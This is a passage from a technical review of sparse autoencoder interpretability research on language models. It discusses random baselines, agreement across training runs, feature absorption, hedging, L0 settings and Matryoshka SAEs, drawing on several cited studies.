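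Part of the reason may be that the tests are imprecise. Probing with one latent is noisy. The gap of 0.03 is slightly smaller than the difference Chanin considered reliable between two single runs, though these scores are averages of three runs. Among 73,728 latents, some will also correlate with almost any topic by chance. In the editing test, a trained mask selects which latents to swap, so an edit can rely on many latents together even if none matches a feature.

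The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can become 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times the feature, giving it a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but they can still align substantially with it.

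A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the maximum cosine for such a direction to about 0.31. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. The editing score is still close to the trained SAE's, which is better evidence for their argument than the result with the 0.8 limit.

Both decoder baselines also leave the encoder free to learn. The encoder determines when and how strongly latents fire, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on this, so an SAE can do well on them with a poor decoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5.

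TopK had no special advantage on Gemma, despite its success on artificial data. Its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test.

### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

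Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

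In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. A control in which every token received fresh random noise as its embedding scored close to chance, so the test can fail when the input has no consistent structure. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

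The mixing equation suggests why random networks can have interpretable latents. Text is already sparse, since most words are rare. If an embedding is a sparse sum x = As, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WA)s,

which has the same sparse sources and a different mixing matrix. The layers of a real network are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear layers roughly preserve this structure too. Such layers even made Gaussian inputs look somewhat sparser. They leave open which of these effects matters more in random transformers.

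An SAE can therefore be correct when it finds a latent for the word "after" in a random network, because the word is a real source in the data and the random layers pass it on. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network learned to represent the word. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because someone can describe it well.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while in random models latents mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. They stress that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, even though the average interpretability score does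 not reflect this.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted this result but thought the automated scoring method partly explained it. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, and the description is easy to check, so a method that weights all latents equally favors simple ones.

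### Steering as a test of what latents do

Some researchers test a latent by steering, which means holding it at a high value while the model generates text and checking whether the text changes as expected. In *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods on Gemma 2, SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Prompting the model to mention a concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that this comparison was unfair to SAEs because it used poorly chosen latents. *AxBench* relied on labels that language models wrote for the latents and applied the same steering strength to every latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the latents that also clearly affected the model's output and chose a strength for each one. With these changes,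 SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still worse than prompting.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language* (Xie, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with a simple baseline, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts. Steering with the single most relevant latent, at a strength that declined from token to token, beat this baseline on mathematical reasoning and matched it on a test of following instructions.

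These replies show that some latents have the effects their labels predict, which interpretability scores alone can't show. They give less evidence about whether a dictionary as a whole is right. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags on each site, so their results apply to concepts for which the SAE had a good latent. A direction that only partly overlaps with a feature may also be enough to steer a model. Running SAEs with frozen decoders through the same selection process would show how much of the success depends on learned directions.

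## Whether repeated training runs find the same features

Because nobody can compare an SAE's latents with the true features of a language model, researchers can instead compare the latents from two training runs that start from different random weights. If the features are recoverable, both runs should find the same ones. Suppose a latent from one run and its match from the other have a cosine similarity of 0.45, which means they are 63 degrees apart. At least one of the two is then more than 31 degrees from the true feature, whatever direction that feature has.

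Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a biased method can make the same mistake every time. PCA always returns the same directions on the same data, but for the two speakers and two microphones, each of those directions mixes both voices. Researchers can also force runs to agree. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains SAEs side by side and forces their latents to align, so the latents agree whether or not they match any feature.

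### Matching latents and codes

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two runs first have to pair their latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latents A1 and A2 come from the first run, and B1 and B2 from the second. A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has cosines of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because the other pairing totals only 1.0.

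Song and colleagues report the average cosine between matched decoder directions, which is the MCC with a second SAE in place of the true features. This average can be low even when both runs find the true features. In one simulation, they trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with only 80 features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with them, but the average cosine between two runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents differed from run to run.

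Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes, because they had proved that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still give different codes for the same activation. After matching the latents, they compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active latents and 20 are shared, the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. They also measure the length of the difference between the two codes, relative to the average length of a code.

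### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE and varied only the random seed for the starting weights. They then matched latents between SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosines were at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

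By this standard, two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%. These figures may vary, since an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gave 53% rather than 42% for what appears to be the same experiment on Pythia-160M.

Even with nine SAEs trained, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% would remain unmatched. The latents therefore seem to divide into some that usually recur and others that almost never do.

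Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description identified which texts activate the latent with 86.5% accuracy. The latent's match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, but it shows that one SAE can miss a pattern that another finds.

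Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred in L1 SAEs on GPT-2, although those SAEs were smaller. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. They suggest that the TopK rule makes the problem worse because a latent's value jumps to zero when it drops out of the top k. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features that the model really uses.

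### Why another group found high agreement

Song and colleagues were more optimistic. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, had an average matched cosine of about 0.80. Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.14. Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the matched latents' automatic descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 received an average of 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 received 1.7.

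The choice of measure explains part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results, but not all of it. An average of 0.80 can include many latents with cosines below 0.7, and Song and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match. But Paulo and Belrose report an average cosine of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average for their SAEs must be below 0.72. This average includes encoder directions, so it isn't exactly comparable with 0.80.

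SAE size probably matters too, since Song and colleagues used half as many latents. They also tried several training settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the output of one component of a layer, while Song and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Song and colleagues used only 500 million training tokens, though, which would tend to lower agreement.

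The two groups also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more across runs than L1 SAEs. Many latents in their L1 SAEs almost never fired, and these lowered the average agreement. Rare latents were also less consistent in their TopK SAEs, where latents that fired on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for those that fired on more than 2.7% of tokens. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which many unmatched latents fired more often than latents found in every run.

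Song and colleagues support their preference for TopK with a test on artificial data that had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. The TopK SAE, which had the correct k, matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, and the L1 SAE scored 0.63. A random dictionary would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the L1 SAE had learned almost nothing, and the test is weak evidence about L1 SAEs that train successfully.

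### Which latents recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that latent's own was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

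About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average latent reappeared in 75% of runs. Their comparison of SAE types supports Paulo and Belrose's finding about the L1 penalty:

| SAE type | Average L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
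| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. But better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability. The JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active latents and had a third as many unstable latents, though it used a few more latents per token. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

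Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also responded more often to the surface form of the text, such as punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell whether a latent was stable 88% of the time from its description alone.

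To measure how much the latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of them to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable ones firing less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it.

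Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automatic interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had high scores. This complicates the idea that SAEs on random networks simply recover the words in the text. If they did, we would expect the same latents in every run.

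The recurring latents can be a starting point for a better SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these latents explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained few unstable latents. But selecting latents this way can't correct a mistake that most runs share.

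### Subspaces that recur without their directions

The unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions change. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, then applied it to other runs. It did almost as well there, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable.

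The region is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Two random subspaces as large as this region would also overlap considerably, so the classifier is better evidence than the overlap.

Gaussian sources behave similarly. If a mixture contains several non-Gaussian sources and two Gaussian ones, the data determine the plane that the Gaussian ones span but not the axes within it. Repeated runs of ICA could therefore find the same plane every time but different axes within it.

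Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern without Gaussian sources. They made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, and the usual guarantee of a unique code doesn't hold for eight active features.

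These 20 directions only partly resemble Gaussian sources. About a third of the data points contain exactly one of them, and subtracting the other seven features would leave that one by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues could therefore recover some of the 20 directions by examining what remained after removing the stable latents. No method could do this for Gaussian sources. An unstable latent in a language model might thus reflect either a limit of SAE training or directions that the data leave undetermined, and its instability alone doesn't show which.

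### More data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using four types of SAE and three language models. Reconstruction needed little data. On Gemma 2 2B, one L1 SAE trained on 5 million activations preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance, on a scale where deleting the activation scores zero, compared with 99.5% for the reference.

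The latents took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues defined a shared latent the same way Paulo and Belrose did. They also counted how often the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner, however low the cosines were. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE type | Activations | Same partner in both matchings | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
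| ReLU with L1 penalty | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

A researcher who looked only at reconstruction could stop training long before the latents resembled those of the reference. Sparse probing and automatic interpretability scores didn't reflect the difference either, and some were higher with less data. Agreement was again higher for the L1 SAEs, but some of them had around 1,000 active latents per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

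This experiment varied the amount of data, not the random seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same position in both SAEs (number 2,782, for instance). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from the shared starting point, and runs with different seeds could agree less. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem in a study that matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind had used the same seed for all the SAEs in that study.

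### Changing the SAE to make it more stable

Nelson and colleagues tried to improve agreement by changing the SAE itself. They made three changes, each on top of the previous one:

1. Signed codes. The SAE keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so it no longer needs pairs of opposite latents.
2. A better-conditioned dictionary, trained with the extra loss term for the restricted isometry condition.
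3. A stronger encoder, the five-step one described earlier.

They tested these changes on Pythia-160M and on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, using SAEs with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time.

| Data and SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine between dictionaries | IoU of active latents | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
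| Artificial: signed codes | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Artificial: and better conditioning | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Artificial: and stronger encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Pythia: TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Pythia: signed codes | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Pythia: and better conditioning | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Pythia: and stronger encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

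On the artificial data, signed codes improved every measure. This test favours signed codes because its sources take both positive and negative values. An ordinary TopK SAE would need two latents for each source, and it had only enough latents for half the sources. On Pythia, signed codes also made repeated runs agree more but slightly worsened the reconstruction. For a typical activation, two runs shared about 31 of their 40 active latents, up from 23 with ordinary TopK.

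On Pythia, the better-conditioned dictionary lowered the IoU from 0.63 to 0.53 with the SAE's own encoder. It raised the IoU from 0.40 to 0.47 when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search that picks latents one at a time. On DINOv2, an image model, it raised the IoU with either method.

With the stronger encoder, repeated runs on the artificial data gave nearly identical results. On Pythia, this encoder had lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK SAEs, but its dictionaries and sets of active latents matched even less across runs. Its codes still differed less than TopK's, which suggests that the mismatches were mostly in small entries.

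Nelson and colleagues think the remaining disagreement comes mainly from training runs getting stuck in different solutions. They also consider whether 4,096 latents are too few for the model's features. Too few latents can lower agreement between runs, as in simulations by Song and colleagues, where SAEs with 80 latents trained on data with 800 features had an average cosine of only 0.60 between runs. But adding latents lowered agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on the same language model, so a larger dictionary may not solve the problem.

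## Features that occur together or one inside another

Repeated training runs could all produce the same wrong dictionary. This is likely when features depend on one another, no matter how sparse they are.

Suppose a language model represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular unit vectors a and d. A token about a cat has the activation a, and a token about a dog has the activation a + d, because every dog is an animal. An SAE that has learned both directions gives the dog token the code (1, 1), which uses two latents and has an L1 norm of 2. Now replace d in the dictionary with the normalized sum (a + d)/√2. The dog token's code becomes (0, 1.41), which uses one latent and has an L1 norm of 1.41. The cat token's code is (1, 0) with either dictionary. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, so the wrong one has the lower loss because its code for the dog token is sparser. Similarly,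 in deconvolution, a blurred signal can have a lower loss than the true one.

When all columns have length one, the L1 norm of an exact code is at least the length of the activation. The wrong dictionary reaches this limit on both tokens, so no dictionary of any size can achieve a lower L1 norm on them without using the constant offset.

Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the wrong dictionary lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59 on every dog token, however few there are. The problem is that the features don't occur in enough different combinations, since "dog" never appears without "animal". In the two-speaker example, the L1 penalty led to the right columns only if each speaker sometimes talked alone. Nelson and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires one input with "animal" and another with "dog" that share no active latents.

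An SAE that starts with the right dictionary can also move to the wrong one without its loss ever rising. Let the second column be d + δa, scaled to length one, and let δ rise from 0 to 1. The dog token is reconstructed exactly when the first latent is 1 − δ and the second is √(1 + δ²), so the L1 norm of the latents falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar proof for columns of any length.

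### Absorption and splitting

Feature absorption occurs when a latent that seems to represent a general concept does not fire on some inputs that contain it, because a more specific latent represents the general direction for those inputs instead. For example, an "animal" latent might fire on cats but not on dogs.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B with a spelling task, for which the right answers are known. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6,510 fires on most tokens that begin with S. It does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect an initial S. This is about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6,510, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction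 as latent 6,510 does.

Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. This no longer had a significant effect once the "starts with S" component had been removed from the latent. The model was therefore using this component to spell the word.

To measure how common this is, they searched for tokens that the classifier recognised but the first-letter latents missed. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent, aligned with the classifier's direction, had by far the largest effect on the spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35%, but note that the measure depends on three thresholds set by hand and covers only first letters. It also misses cases in which the effect is spread across several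 latents or the main latent fires weakly.

Weak firing occurs when feature strengths vary. In a toy model with four perpendicular features, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 while the child's stayed at 1. When both were active, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The child's latent supplied a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent added whatever was missing. The value of the parent's latent is therefore a poor measure of the concept's strength.

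Feature splitting is a related change in which one latent in a small SAE, such as "mathematics", splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, such as "algebra" and "geometry". If no general latent remains, each narrow latent's direction includes part of the general one. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there and its strongest examples still fit its label. A latent for a dangerous behaviour could therefore look reliable but miss one specific form of it.

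### Which dependent features can be stable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains both effects with a condition that latents must satisfy at any optimum. The condition rules out any latent that fires only while another particular latent is active. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, non-negative codes and an encoder that always finds the best code, so it leaves out the amortisation gap.

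For two latents that are each sometimes silent, let c be the cosine between their columns and m₂ the average value of the second latent. Consider only the inputs on which the first latent is silent. The condition then says that

lowest value of z₂ ≤ (1 − c)·m₂ ≤ highest value of z₂,

and the same must hold with the latents exchanged. If the columns are perpendicular, c is 0, so the second latent must at some point rise above its own average while the first is silent.

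Suppose the first latent is "animal" and the second is "dog". Whenever "animal" is inactive, "dog" is inactive too, so the highest value is 0. The condition can then hold only if c = 1, which would mean that the two latents have the same direction. A parent and its child therefore can't both appear in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them.

After absorption, the two latents mean "dog" and "animal other than a dog", with c = 0.71. If the second latent fires with a value of 1 on 4% of tokens, its average is 0.04 and the middle term is about 0.01. When "dog" is not firing, the second latent takes values from 0 to 1, so the condition holds. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

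Many other dependent features can be stable. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", are stable when their directions are perpendicular. They are stable at any angle if each is absent from at least half of the inputs. The same is true if categories can overlap but each sometimes appears alone. Two sparse features are also stable if turning one off leaves the range of the other unchanged. They may be strongly correlated, because the condition depends on which combinations ever occur, not how often.

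Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee that an SAE learns the right directions. In another toy test by Chanin and colleagues, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, which is enough to satisfy the condition. Absorption still occurred in part: the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Tilting the child's column slightly towards the parent lowers the penalty in proportion to the tilt. The extra error on inputs that contain only the child grows with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt lowers the penalty more than it raises the error.

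Dorrell also tested whether real SAEs meet the condition. An SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small had 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test. On the kind of web text used in training, none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. There were no violations on English Wikipedia either, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The number of violations also rose as the SAE was applied to layers further from layer 8.

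The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because a single input on which one latent fires strongly without the other is often enough for a nearly perpendicular pair to pass. We also can't tell from this result whether the network lacks hierarchies or training has removed them from the dictionary. The test takes little compute and is more useful as a warning that an SAE no longer suits the data it is being used on. It covers only pairs and samples of up to 100 latents, and the condition it checks is necessary but not sufficient.

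### Dictionaries with ever more latents

A wide enough dictionary can split even independent features. Suppose each image shows one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction. Twenty latents can describe every image with an L1 norm of 2. With a hundred latents, an SAE could give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own latent and lower the norm to 1.41. Researchers call this feature composition. The colours and shapes may be identifiable in an SAE with 20 latents, but with 100, a solution with no latents for individual colours or shapes does better on the sparse objective.

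Dorrell shows that if an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent that points straight at the input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary therefore has one latent for every ray that starts at the SAE's constant offset and contains data. Inputs close enough to the offset activate no latent. For real activations, almost every input would have its own latent.

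SAEs in use are far narrower than this, so the limit describes what widening a dictionary tends toward more than how current SAEs behave. It still means that widening a dictionary until features stop splitting won't reveal how many features a network has.

### Dictionaries with too few latents

Narrower dictionaries reduce absorption but introduce a different error, hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The parent was active on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, when ideally it would have contained only the parent.

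The squared error explains this number. The best single direction is the one along which the data have the largest average square. The averages of the squares and products of the two features form the matrix

(0.25, 0.05; 0.05, 0.05),

and its leading direction is (1, 0.24). A direction with some of the child in it is slightly worse when the parent appears alone but better when the two appear together. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove it, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure one.

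Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the two features tended to occur together, the latent mixed them unless the L1 penalty was high enough. When they tended not to occur together, the latent learned the first feature minus some of the second. When they were independent, the latent learned the first feature correctly, and the SAE's constant offset absorbed the average of the second. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly when they were correlated without a hierarchy, so the hedging in these cases was caused by having too few latents.

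Dorrell reaches the same conclusion from a condition on what a dictionary leaves out. An optimal dictionary that has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador" has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old columns should lose those parts. They measured how far the old columns moved along the new directions, compared with a copy of the SAE that continued training without new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect was large in SAEs with up to about 4,000 latents and much smaller in wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536 latents.

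One added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to a related feature, as expected: "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. But the measured effect may include some ordinary drift, because new latents are likely to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, and old columns may also move more along those directions than along random ones.

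### Setting L0 too low or too high

An SAE can have enough latents in total but be unable to use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. On average 11 features were active, so the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with the correct number of latents and different L0 settings.

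| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features, and latents for frequent features were the worst |
| 11 | All the true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, but also mixtures |

These data contain no superposition and no hierarchy, so the wrong L0 alone caused the mixtures. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. When only five latents can fire but eleven features are active, latents that combine parts of co-occurring features can reconstruct more of the activation.

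How the latents mix features depends on how the features are correlated. In a smaller test with five features, one was positively correlated with each of the other four. The true L0 was 2, and training started from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive amount of the first feature. When the correlations were negative instead, they picked up a negative amount. When L0 is too low, the true dictionary is provably not even a local minimum.

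Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the one with the lower error at each L0. When L0 is below its true value, this would lead them to reject a perfect SAE. Starting training with L0 too low also causes lasting errors. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

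Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. They train SAEs at many values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine between all pairs of columns in each SAE. Mixed latents share components, so their columns overlap and raise this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0.

They applied the measure to SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama the average had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range but rose sharply when L0 was low. In both models the rise began at an L0 of around 200, which was also where sparse probing worked best on a set of more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that L0 is set too low in most SAEs in use.

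The evidence is stronger against very low L0s than for any particular value. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.017, so a low average cosine doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. The advice on L0 also conflicts with the search for stable latents, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs on GPT-2 agreed less across runs as L0 rose from 32 to 80. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the cosine measure alongside other tests.

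### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

If wide dictionaries cause absorption and narrow ones cause hedging, choosing a different width only exchanges one error for the other. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train dictionaries of several sizes inside one SAE. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

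loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first i groups.

Suppose the first group contains the "animal" latent and the second contains "dog". If "animal" is inactive on a dog token, the first reconstruction lacks both directions and has a squared error of 2. If "animal" is active, the error is 1. The nested loss therefore penalizes solutions in which a general latent is inactive on some tokens and specific latents supply its direction instead.

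On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, both with about 65,000 latents. These are the results for an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Training took about 50% longer with five groups. The gain extends beyond spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on words for girls and women, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one without such gaps. The Matryoshka SAEs also scored much better on Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation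 Removal, but Chanin's audit found that scores on these two tests often don't track how well an SAE recovers the true features.

The first groups of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively narrow SAEs, so they suffer from hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of "dog" to the encoder direction for "animal", while absorption subtracts it. They weighted the loss of each inner group to make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group's loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's, and the resulting SAEs did better on sparse probing and splitting than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every latent, and when the true features are unknown, researchers can only choose the weights by indirect tests.

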